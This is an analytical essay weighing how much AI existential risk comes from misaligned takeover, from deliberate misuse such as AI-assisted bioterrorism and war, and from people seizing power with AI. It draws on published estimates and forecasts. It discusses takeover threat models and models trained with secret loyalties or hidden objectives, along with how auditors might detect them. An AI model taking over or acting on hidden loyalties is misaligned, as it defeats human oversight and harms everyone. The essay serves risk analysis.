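Yudkowsky and Soares argue that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). MIRI argues that whoever builds a powerful technology can ordinarily use it against others, but that anyone who built an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with anything like today's methods would lose control of it, whether they were a terrorist, a company, a dictator or a democracy. In MIRI's words, "the ASI has you". On this view, people could misuse a superintelligence or seize power with it only if somebody first learned to steer one.

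This puts the risks in sequence, so their shares depend mostly on the chance that the first step fails. The table assumes that a superintelligence nobody can steer always takes over, and that people with a steerable one have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

| Chance that nobody can steer it | Probability of misaligned takeover | Probability of catastrophe caused by people | Takeover's share |
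|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 18% |

A reader can accept the order and still attribute most of the risk to people, as in the last row, so the order argument is only as strong as the pessimism about alignment behind it. MIRI's view is close to the first row. Its research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. Even MIRI doesn't regard a steerable superintelligence as harmless. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that someone who had one would probably gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

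The argument also assumes that AI goes from manageable to superintelligent quickly. Christiano doubts this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects that before any AI can overpower humanity with exotic technology, slightly weaker systems will either have killed people in "more boring ways" or have greatly advanced human research, including alignment research.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* would consider takeover three times less likely if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent. That reduction would lower takeover in the table's middle row from 50% to about 17%, and its share from 67% to 29%. The three years would also give terrorists and would-be dictators time to use AI that is powerful but still obedient.

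### Permanence

Human regimes fall when rulers die, lose wars or change their minds, but an AI that had taken over might never do any of these things. A human ruler would presumably also keep some ordinary human values, such as a liking for friendship and games. If so, a smaller share of human seizures of power than of AI takeovers would count as existential catastrophes. Someone who thought coups and AI takeovers equally likely, but expected every takeover and only one coup in four to be permanent, would assign seizure of power a fifth of the combined existential risk.

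History is a weak guide to how long such a regime would last, because past rulers needed soldiers and officials who could desert them, and AI may remove that need. The claim about values is also disputed. One commenter in an online debate thought that a universe run by AIs that had taken over would have 10% to 30% of the value of a human-controlled one, while a universe run by aliens would have 50% to 90%. Another commenter found this bizarre, because AIs learn from human data and aliens do not.

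Davidson expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person. But he thinks the AIs and people that would seize power are probably worse than average. If an AI takes over, its training has at least partly failed, and since people know much less about AI values than about human ones, its values could be very bad. A person who takes over is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and may be vengeful or sadistic, which an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be.

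Davidson concedes that a dictator who already has everything has less reason to mistreat people. He leans toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, though he presents this as a rough note and has limited confidence in it. His conclusion doesn't directly change anyone's shares, because shares are based on the number of catastrophes, not how bad each one is. But it undermines the case for leaving dictatorships out of the count on the grounds that a human would be in charge.

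### Resilience

Ngo gave little weight to risks other than takeover, partly because he considers the world robust. Survivors of a plague or a war can rebuild when it eventually ends, but a hostile AI would notice the rebuilding and work against it.

Nielsen calls this confidence in human institutions the best reply to his own pandemic scenario. He grants that for every failure such as asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of innovations whose early problems people largely solved. But he doubts that this record will continue if AI makes dangerous technology arrive much faster. Experts can also miss a sudden change in their own field, as Admiral William Leahy did when he told President Truman, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

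Nielsen also worries that some cheap, easily made technology could kill nearly everyone, an idea Bostrom calls the Vulnerable World Hypothesis. One candidate is mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria and might not be recognised by immune systems. Scientists were already working toward some of the basic components when a group of them published a warning and stopped. The case fits Ngo's view at least as well as Nielsen's, because the scientists saw the danger before anyone had built the bacteria.

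Deliberate misuse is harder for a resilient society to handle than an accident, because it also has someone directing it. A group that wants everyone dead can release a second virus after the first one fails. The resilience argument is therefore strongest for unplanned disasters and one-off attacks.

The argument from recovery works badly against gradual disempowerment, where there may be no shock to recover from. Critch, Kulveit and others who think competition alone could be disastrous describe a pressure that continues for as long as firms and states gain by replacing people with AI. In an interview summarised by Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%. By doom he means the destruction of much of what humanity values, which he thinks competition could cause even if alignment succeeds. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require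 a hostile mind, so the argument from motive doesn't help to rank it below takeover either. The main reply is that a slow decline gives people time to notice and agree on a response. That is a reason to lower the estimate for gradual disempowerment, but how much depends on how well rivals can cooperate.

### Selection

The ranking may also reflect who makes the estimates. People who find misalignment frightening are more likely to work on it, and most surveys that divide the risk have gone to people who do that work. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers would give misalignment a 70% share and half would give it 30%. If 200 of the first group and 50 of the second go into AI safety, the average in a survey of the field will be 62%, compared with 50% for all 1,000, even though nobody has reasoned badly or changed their mind.

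Published samples show some selection. Both the 2020 survey and Bensinger's went to people already working on long-term AI risk. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) draws on interviews with six researchers, none of them sceptics. Hadshar acknowledges this and explains that a representative sample would have cost too much and that these researchers knew the evidence well. She judged the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive". One of the six gave about 60% of the weight to conceptual arguments and 40% to observed examples. The choice of respondents matters more when estimates depend so much on how convincing people find an argument.

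Nielsen adds a financial explanation. AI companies pay for alignment research because it makes their products more useful, and he believes the growth of this research has made people think alignment is the central problem. He offers no data for this, and he says the arguments came largely from people outside the industry, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so company money can't explain where they started. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, however, Christiano describes strong social and political incentives to talk about how AI affects existing conflicts and shifts power instead of misalignment. He thought people were drawn to risks that sound less like science fiction.

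The choice of categories may also have affected the estimates. Three of the six options in the 2020 survey were misalignment scenarios. A respondent with no opinion who divided 100% equally among the options would have given misalignment 50%, and the actual average was 49%. Psychologists have found that people who divide a probability among listed options tend toward equal shares. The match could still be a coincidence, because many individual answers were very unequal. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of respondents a list with one misalignment scenario and three in which people misuse AI or seize power, but nobody seems to have done so.

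If safety researchers entered the field partly because they already agreed about the risk, their agreement is weak evidence for the estimates. Even strong evidence of this selection would not show that the estimates are wrong, though. Readers would have to rely on the arguments themselves, especially on how likely developers are to learn to steer very capable AI.

There is also some evidence that working on AI safety doesn't determine people's views. Most respondents in 2020 had become less worried about the "Superintelligence" scenario since entering the field, and Christiano, who has spent years on alignment, gives takeover slightly less than half of his total. A stronger test would be to ask people the same question before they start work on AI safety and again several years later, and also to ask specialists in biosecurity or democratic government who know the arguments equally well.

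## How much risk is assigned to deliberate misuse?

Biosecurity specialists have studied one kind of misuse, an AI-assisted epidemic, in far more detail than AI safety researchers have. But their figures are for outbreaks that kill about 100,000 people or more, a threshold far below existential catastrophe. Authors who estimate the existential risk from misuse, such as Ngo (about 7%), usually offer a single guess.

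A full estimate has to include how many people are able and willing to attack, how much AI raises their chance of success, how much harm would result, and how likely that harm is to become an existential catastrophe. The specialists mostly leave out the last of these.

### From capable people to an epidemic

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, models attacks in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He leaves out states and other biological weapons such as anthrax. His model multiplies six quantities:

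- the number of people at each level of training: about 150,000 with a doctorate in laboratory biology, 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering, and 200 million others
- the fraction of each group who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the fraction whom the police or other defences would still stop
- the fraction who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic, about 20%
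- the number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million

Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI can coach people through laboratory work and help them plan an attack. In that future, an extra 10% of science graduates could make a virus as complex as influenza. The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises from 89,000 to 981,000, and the annual chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to about 1.0% if nobody adds new protections.

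The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti expects the newcomers, most of whom aren't specialists, to be less likely to try. He assumes that even with AI's help, about 0.06 in a million capable science graduates would try each year, compared with 0.3 in a million biologists with doctorates. His rounded figures imply that these biologists account for about half of the likely attempts at baseline and about a tenth once AI can coach everyone else.

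Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure is wide, from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his work gave somewhat lower medians, with the annual risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Willingness to carry out such attacks is especially hard to estimate because they have been so rare. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who argues that disturbed people without skills might gain the most from AI. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the combined risk across millions of people over several years. At Righetti's 1.0% a year, the chance of at least one epidemic in ten years is nearly 10%.

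Many participants in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament doubted that attackers would choose biological weapons, which are hard to aim, over bullets and bombs. That is a good reason to expect few attempts by people with a political goal, but some participants noted that it doesn't apply to a group that wants everyone dead.

### What biosecurity experts forecast

The best-known forecasts come from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study of large language models (LLMs) by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They answered first without any assumption about AI, and then for several possible futures.

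| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include measures against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and a law that makes sellers of synthetic DNA screen their customers and orders. The 0.4% is down from 1.25%, not 1.5%, because the experts considered safeguards only in the scenario with many capable non-experts. In that scenario, safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI adds. By these estimates, AI would add only about 0.1 percentage points a year if governments and companies adopted the safeguards.

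Most of the experts thought AI would match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a risk of about 1.5%.

But forecasters did not seem to raise their estimates that far. Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 forecasters about a nearly identical event (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*), and the median was again 0.3%. The panels were different, which may explain some of the gap. Forecasters may also find a test result less alarming once it has happened and no epidemic has followed. Either way, the 1.5% is a weaker guide to present risk than it first appears.

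These forecasts also include some events that aren't misuse. Parry and colleagues counted accidents such as laboratory leaks as "human-caused". Some of the 0.3% risk would also exist without AI.

### From mass death to existential catastrophe

If the 1.5% applied every year for 25 years, the chance of at least one epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths would be about 31%. Suppose also that misaligned takeover has a 10% chance over the same period, and that the two never both occur. If every such epidemic counts as a catastrophe, misuse makes up about three quarters of the combined risk. The next table shows how quickly that share falls when only existential catastrophes count.

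| Epidemics that become existential catastrophes | Existential risk from misuse | Misuse's share, with takeover at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.1% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.31% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The lower rows are easier to defend if the epidemic is just above the threshold, since 100,000 deaths is roughly 0.001% of humanity. Even the 10 million deaths at the top of Righetti's range would be little more than 0.1%. An author who assigns misuse a large share of existential risk must expect epidemics much deadlier than these, or have some reason to think the survivors could never recover.

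The 2022 tournament suggests that people disagree more about this step than about the attack itself. The median superforecaster gave a 0.012% chance that pathogens, natural or engineered, would cause human extinction by 2100. The median among seven biological risk experts was 1.01%, more than 80 times as high. Yet the two groups gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory escapes and the use of biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route, or that the experts may have been thinking of other routes, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own. Extinction caused that way would usually be counted as misaligned takeover, so even the experts' 1% may overstate the risk from misuse.

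The main technical reason to expect deadlier epidemics is that AI might help people find new viruses rather than make known ones. When Righetti adds this ability to his model, expected deaths from these attacks rise from 14,000 to 50,000 a year. Neither figure gives the chance that a single attack ends civilisation.

### What the evidence of 2026 changes

Until recently, most evidence that AI helps beginners with biology came from written tests. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) instead gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that stand in for making a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading LLMs from mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared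 with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to show that AI makes no difference. The results are compatible with LLMs multiplying the success rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues later combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on the core sequence about 1.3 times as likely, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. People with LLMs also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with LLMs had a lower opinion of LLMs by the end.

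This result should lower most estimates, because forecasters had expected LLMs to help more. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecaster had predicted success rates of 27% with LLMs and 12% without. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Lowering estimates by about a third seems reasonable for models of that generation.

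Righetti's model gives similar results. If AI makes everyone 1.3 times as likely to be capable and changes nothing else, his estimate rises from a baseline of 0.15% a year to about 0.20%. At 2.35 times, the top of the trial's range, it rises to about 0.35%. Both are well below the 1.0% he gives for a future in which AI is a good coach.

The trial doesn't justify a low estimate for much newer models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that LLMs raised beginners' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%, although they gave no clear benefit on long written answers about virology. People can evidently get useful knowledge from LLMs, even if it doesn't yet help much in the laboratory, so there is reason to expect later trials to find a larger effect. But that doesn't justify tripling the estimated risk of an epidemic. The forecasters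 in Parry and colleagues' survey said that if a future trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without, they would put the annual risk at 0.7%, about double their estimate. The risk would rise less than laboratory success because an attacker also needs a motive and has to avoid being caught.

AI developers have been more worried. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could be useful for biological weapons. Neither statement gives a measured effect on what people can do. Both also concern models without safeguards, so they are little help in estimating the risk from a model whose safeguards work.

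These warnings should still raise an estimate somewhat. If they persuade someone that the chance that AI has crossed Righetti's coaching threshold is 30% rather than 10%, that person's estimate of annual risk before any safeguards should rise from about 0.24% to about 0.4%. This increase is larger than the reduction the trial produced in forecasters' estimates, but it depends on how much the person trusts the companies' judgement.

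This evidence doesn't change misuse's share of existential risk by much. If one epidemic in 100 becomes an existential catastrophe, lowering the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 0.2% reduces the existential risk over 25 years from about 0.07% to 0.05%.

### Weapons other than viruses

Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, looks at a wider range of weapons for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He groups eight military technologies by how soon AI could make them more dangerous:

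- **Near term:** biological weapons and cyberattacks
- **More than five years away:** autonomous drones, automated strategic command, and faster weapons research
- **Long term:** advanced nuclear arms, nanotechnology weapons and weapons in orbit

Biological weapons and cyberattacks come first because AI could help with them mainly through software and expertise, without new factories. The order is based on how soon each threat could arise, and some of the long-term weapons could be the most destructive.

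Martin scores scenarios from 1 to 10 for plausibility and for severity, but gives no probabilities. A severity of 10 means that existential catastrophe is certain.

| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists get cheap, highly destructive weapons | 5 | 8 |
| The United States and China fight a war with weapons worse than nuclear arms | 4 | 9 |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war between NATO and Russia | 5 | 7 |
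| Unreliable AI spreads through the economy and government | 7 | 2 |

Martin describes the scores as initial intuitions meant to show which scenarios deserve more research. If read as percentages, they would give terrorism alone a 40% chance of causing an existential catastrophe (50% × 80%), which Martin does not claim.

Martin's discussion of terrorism is more useful for judging whether a catastrophe would become existential. He did not rate terrorism as more severe, because few people want to kill everyone and a single attack by a poorly funded group would be unlikely to do so. But he argues that once millions of people can make biological weapons, survivors who try to rebuild remain exposed to further attacks. If he is right, treating each epidemic as a separate event with a small chance of ending civilisation understates the risk. His argument depends on defences failing to catch up,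 which he considers far from certain.

### Whether war between states counts

Martin considers war the greatest threat from misuse, although he thinks terrorism may be comparable. This ranking depends on defining misuse broadly, as any existential catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions rather than by AI acting against its operators. The 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett listed war and misuse as separate options.

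One argument for counting war as misuse is that people choose to build and use the weapons. States also have money, laboratories and armies that terrorists lack, so leaving states out could exclude the most capable users of AI. Martin points to the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme as evidence that governments will spend years on weapons with little clear military value.

On the other hand, governments at war usually want to win or survive, and a weapon that might kill their own citizens serves neither aim. The remedies also differ, since screening DNA orders may stop a terrorist but would do little to prevent a false alarm between two nuclear powers. Some wars involve no intention to cause mass harm until very late. If misuse requires that intention, Martin's scenario of a war between the United States and China could qualify, because the attack is deliberate and the fighting escalates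 to strikes on whole populations, but his scenario of a war between NATO and Russia fits poorly, because it begins with a malfunctioning warning system.

Whether war counts as misuse can change misuse's share of the risk more than all the laboratory evidence can. In the 2020 survey, war and misuse together received 26% of the risk on average, in roughly equal parts, so excluding war cuts misuse's share to about 13%. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the total existential risk at about 12%, with half of that, or 6 percentage points, from catastrophes in which people don't lose control of AI. That half includes both nuclear war and engineered pandemics that AI makes worse, but the paper gives no separate figure for either. If war accounted for 4 of the 6 points and deliberate pandemics for 1, misuse would make up 8% of the total risk without war and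 42% with it.

Martin supports the view that war is a large part of misuse risk by citing Christiano, who assigned around 40% of his probability of catastrophes other than takeover to more destructive wars or terrorism. But that figure combines war with terrorism, so the share for war alone is unknown.

Authors who include war also have to decide how much of its risk to attribute to AI. Suppose an existential war has a 5% chance without AI and a 7% chance with it, and misaligned takeover has a 10% chance. If only the 2 percentage points that AI adds are counted, war makes up about 17% of the combined AI risk. If every war in which AI plays a part is counted, and that covers all 7 points, war's share is about 41%.

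## How much risk is assigned to people seizing power with AI?

Terrorists and armies at war would use AI mainly to destroy things, but someone who seizes power with it wants to keep the country running and rule it. Published probabilities for such a seizure of power are even scarcer than for misuse. The fullest case for taking the risk seriously is a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which *AI-enabled coups* summarises. Davidson has also explained the argument in several long interviews, one of which contains what appears to be the only separate estimate of the risk.

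### The check that AI could remove

Dictators need other people to collect taxes, run prisons and drive tanks. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials may leak a plan or quietly ignore an order. Even a ruler with enormous formal power has to keep enough of these people content, because otherwise they might help someone else take over. Rob Wiblin, a host at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, made this point with the old saying "no person rules alone" when he and Davidson discussed the report.

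AI that can do these jobs and does what its owner wants would remove the limit. A ruler who replaced soldiers and civil servants with obedient robots and software could stay in office even after losing nearly everyone's support.

Davidson thinks the same change could happen earlier inside an AI company. Hundreds of people now help build a leading model, and any of them might notice and report a colleague who was tampering with it. If AI systems replace those researchers, one person at the top could decide what the next system will value without needing anyone else to take part. He expects AI research to be among the first kinds of work that companies automate, because automating it is very profitable and the developers know the work well.

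He also expects few organisations to have systems this powerful. Training a leading model already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first company to automate its research might turn a small lead into a large one within a year, and a government might merge the leading projects for national security. The argument relies on this forecast and is much weaker if many companies' systems remain about equally capable.

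### Three routes to power

The simplest route to seizing power is for a head of state to demand AI that is openly loyal to him. Davidson described on AXRP how this might happen in the United States. In his scenario, tension with China leads the country to rush robots into its armed forces, and the president insists that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have. People object that he could use it to stage a coup, but he has loyal supporters and a record of punishing opponents, so he gets his way.

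He then doesn't need a brilliant strategy and may never order a massacre, because the robots can send protesters home and he can replace any official who resists. Davidson thinks this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text prohibits it. This route suits presidents and prime ministers, who already have a claim to the army's obedience. It requires armies to have such weapons. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, forecasters on the website Metaculus give a 30% chance that a G20 country will field a lethal weapon with no human in the loop by 2030.

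People who cannot openly demand an AI's obedience would need one that is secretly loyal to them. Nathan Reeves, the fictional project head, uses this method. Executives and senior engineers at AI companies are best placed to create secret loyalties because they control how the systems are trained, although 80,000 Hours also mentions foreign adversaries and factions within a government. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but these are crude and easy to detect. Auditors could look for more sophisticated ones by inspecting the training data or testing a model in many situations, but they might fail if the company restricts their access or has much more capable AI than they do.

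A coup by a company sounds odd because it has few precedents. The nearest one Davidson mentions is an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country. He knows of no arms manufacturer that has tried to take over its own government. Such a manufacturer would need soldiers to operate its weapons, and those soldiers are committed to the rule of law. Several rival suppliers would also have to conspire. A company whose AI ran most of the country's weapons would face neither obstacle.

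Company leaders, or a few officials in charge of a national AI project, could also keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan a seizure of power. Davidson estimates that 1% of a leading developer's computing power could provide the equivalent of a million clever, hard-working people looking for ways to do so. But he is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough alone. The most obvious advice such a system could give is to get loyal AI into the army, openly or secretly. Without that, the plotters would need something like a hidden complex of automated factories that builds a drone force, which requires far more capable AI.

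80,000 Hours also includes the risk of hacking, which could give a foreign state control over another country's military AI. A government therefore may not be able to prevent coups just by choosing trustworthy people to run its AI.

### The published numbers

In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025), Davidson guessed, with the United States in mind, that the risk of an AI-enabled coup over roughly the next thirty years was 10%. Based on existing political trends alone, ignoring AI, he would say about 2%. The 10% estimate was rough, and the transcript in The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* gives his words as "10% or something".

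Most of the 10% therefore depends on what Davidson expects from AI. He gave three reasons for the increase: he expects very fast AI progress, American politicians show little interest in regulating AI companies, and institutions are doing a poor job of restraining the president. Someone who accepts his view of politics but expects AI to stall should put the risk close to 2%.

Docker also asked about the next five years, and Davidson gave no number. He doesn't expect the risk to be spread evenly over time. If it were, a 10% risk over thirty years would come to about 1.7% over any five. He said he would see no risk within five years if AI could not speed up its own development. In his fast scenario, companies automate AI research after three years, a few people control superintelligent AI after four, and a seizure of power follows a year later.

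On AXRP he ranked AI-enabled coups "maybe second behind AI takeover" in importance and above terrorism with AI-designed pathogens, though he gave no number and said he hadn't thought about the comparison in depth. He ranked coups above terrorism because many people want more power and some of them will control AI, whereas few people want everyone dead and society can work on defences against them. He also considers coups more important than takeover "on the margin", because so few people work on the problem that an extra person would do more good there. That doesn't imply that coups are more likely than takeover.

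Davidson's ranking suggests that he thinks AI is more likely than a person to take over the world. Importance depends on both how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and he ranks AI takeover as more important even though he leans toward thinking it would be less bad than a human takeover. The inference is weak because it combines two tentative remarks from different places.

80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems and ranks AI takeover first. It calls the probability of extreme power concentration "high enough to be very concerning" but gives no figure. Its ranking also considers how neglected and how solvable each problem is. Only a few dozen people work on power concentration, so it could rank highly even if it were much less likely than takeover.

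The philosopher Will MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was looking for neglected challenges "in the same ballpark of importance" as AI takeover. His list includes concentration of power, destructive technologies, the governance of space and digital rights, but inclusion on it is not an estimate of probability.

Daniel Kokotajlo's best-known work on the subject is a story that he and his colleagues published in 2025. It has two endings, human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The endings show that he treats a permanent human regime as a serious alternative to extinction, though not that he gives each a 50% chance. His team's later plan for a slower transition includes spreading AI's power widely.

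In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt defines takeover as a seizure of power by AIs that no human group controls, so his estimates of deaths after a takeover don't apply to people seizing power with AI.

| Source | Event | Horizon | Condition | Figure or ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup, with the United States in mind | 30 years | None | About 10% |
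| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution | Coup in the United States | 30 years | Ignoring AI | About 2% |
| Davidson in The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup | 5 years | None | "A risk", no number |
| Davidson on AXRP | AI-enabled coups, compared with other AI risks | None stated | None | Second to AI takeover in importance |
| 80,000 Hours | A small group makes all the important decisions | None stated | None | Among the most pressing problems, with AI takeover first |
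| MacAskill in 80,000 Hours | Challenges from rapid progress, including concentration of power | None stated | Human-level AI arrives soon | Similar in importance to AI takeover |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Irreversible concentration of power | None stated | The events of their scenario | One of two endings |

The commenter's 40%, the 18% for power centralisation in Saeri and colleagues' study, and the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of more authoritarian countries all cover something broader than people seizing power with AI, so they don't belong in the table.

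Even Davidson's event has no clear boundary. 80,000 Hours notes that people disagree about how far a leader must go in weakening the courts and the press before it counts as a coup. Two forecasters could expect the same events in Washington and give different probabilities because one of them counts only a military takeover as a coup.

### From a coup to an existential catastrophe

A coup in one country becomes an existential catastrophe only if the new regime comes to dominate the world, lasts, and makes the future much worse. Each step's probability should be conditional on the earlier steps having happened.

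Davidson suggests that a regime with the best AI could conquer other countries or sell them AI systems secretly loyal to the regime. It could also give a foreign politician exclusive access to superintelligent AI in return for obedience. It might outgrow the rest of the world without fighting, but according to 80,000 Hours, the country would have to start with more than half of the world's output, give up some gains from trade, and stop its technology from spreading. No country currently has more than a quarter of world output.

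It is more plausible that a regime would stay in power if it were global. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes and uprisings would have little effect. AI systems could keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. A regime that controlled a single country would still face rivals, though 80,000 Hours suggests that such a regime might use threats to make them recognise it permanently.

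People disagree most about the last step, which is how bad rule by a tiny group would be. A group with unchecked power could commit atrocities, as the Khmer Rouge did when they murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. Even a well-meaning group could make its moral blind spots permanent, as the Romans would have done with slavery. The counterargument is that AI might produce so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no personal cost. 80,000 Hours mentions this argument but doesn't find it very persuasive.

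Davidson thinks rule by ten people would be very bad but clearly better than rule by one, because the ten would hold a wider range of moral views and would have to compromise. He also thinks selection for psychopaths would be slightly weaker.

The table applies three sets of invented probabilities to Davidson's 10%. Its last row assumes a 10% chance of misaligned takeover over the same period and no other risks, and it counts each bad future only once.

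| Step | Sceptical reader | Middle view | Alarmed reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coup succeeds in the United States within 30 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The regime comes to dominate the world | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| It lasts | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| The future is much worse as a result | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Seizure of power's share of the combined risk | 4% | 15% | 36% |

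All three readers accept Davidson's figure, but the resulting shares differ by a factor of nine. Some of this difference may come from different definitions of existential catastrophe. If any permanent loss of humanity's control over its future counts as one, the last step is certain even if the ruler is kind, and the middle view rises from 1.8% to 2.4%.

The table also leaves out risks that don't begin with a coup. Davidson imagines an America that avoids a coup while Xi Jinping, who already holds power, uses AI to make his control of China unbreakable. He calls this a permanent loss for the world, though it would directly affect only about a sixth of humanity. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a similar case in which a few oligarchs make the important decisions while contented voters go on holding elections. A full estimate would have to add such cases to the risk of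 a coup.

### Would a human ruler be better than an AI?

Many people assume that a human dictator would leave a better future than a misaligned AI, simply because the dictator is human. This assumption affects the last step in the table and may be one reason human takeover gets less attention. As described earlier, Davidson argues against it on the grounds that current AI systems behave better than most people and that anyone who seizes control of the world is likely to be worse than the average person.

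One reply is that AI values may be better on average but are much more uncertain. According to the discussion of Davidson's note, this matters because a takeover is itself evidence of bad values, so the comparison should be between the worst cases rather than the averages.

Suppose researchers could score values, and that people average 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, while AIs average 60 with a standard deviation of 30. If both follow a bell curve and only the worst 5% of each would seize power, the people who seize power would average about 29 points and the AIs about −2. AI takeover would then be much worse, even though the typical AI has better values than the typical person. If the standard deviation for AIs were also 10, the AIs that seized power would average about 39, and AI takeover would be better. At a standard deviation of 15, the two would be about equal. The dispute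 therefore depends heavily on how widely AI values could vary, and the good behavior of current models is little evidence about that.

This calculation assumes that the path to power selects for bad values, which may be unfair to people. Past dictators had to enjoy dominating others and be good at political intrigue. One commenter suggested that taking over with AI might depend more on technical foresight and on understanding how much is at stake, so it isn't clear that the winner would have worse values than the average person. Davidson expects the heads of AI companies to be more competent rulers than heads of state would be, though he adds that some of them are dogmatic. But competence makes a future better only if the ruler's aims are decent. Another concern is that a single ruler has nobody to argue with, and people have often improved their moral views by having to defend them.

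Some of the disagreement is about whether Davidson claims that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover in expectation or only that it might be worse, which is easier to defend. A commenter on Davidson's note recalled that people at the Center on Long-Term Risk had often discussed which would be worse, and that others on the forum had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The same commenter pointed out that the title says only *might*, while many readers seemed to take it as a claim about the average outcome.

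### Institutions, rivals and disloyal machines

The historical record is the best evidence against a high estimate. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that more than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century, most of them outside mature democracies. Courts, newspapers, legislatures and most rich people stand to lose from a coup, and they would use AI to resist one if they could tell what was happening.

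A coup can be carried out by a small group. 80,000 Hours cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and 10 in Ghana. Such small forces can win because everyone else is waiting to see who will resist, and AI could make it easier to spread confusion during that wait. A country's democratic past also doesn't guarantee that its institutions will hold. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for 40 years before Hugo Chávez won an election and began to remove the checks on his power.

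Rival companies and states are a second obstacle. Filan asked Davidson why other people wouldn't use their own powerful AI to stop a plotter. If several companies have similar systems, a plotter at one of them faces opponents of equal strength, and auditors have equally good tools for finding secret loyalties. Davidson's answer depends on one group pulling far ahead once AI does AI research. This may be the most uncertain part of his argument, since 80,000 Hours accepts that AI doing AI research may speed up progress only a little, or not at all. Competition helps less against a president who demands openly loyal robots, because he can order them from several suppliers.

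Rivalry can also make a seizure more tempting. 80,000 Hours considers it unclear whether concentrated power would increase or reduce other AI risks overall. A country or company that had already won might face less pressure to cut corners on safety and would have no rival to fight a war with, but the contest to win would give everyone reason to take risks.

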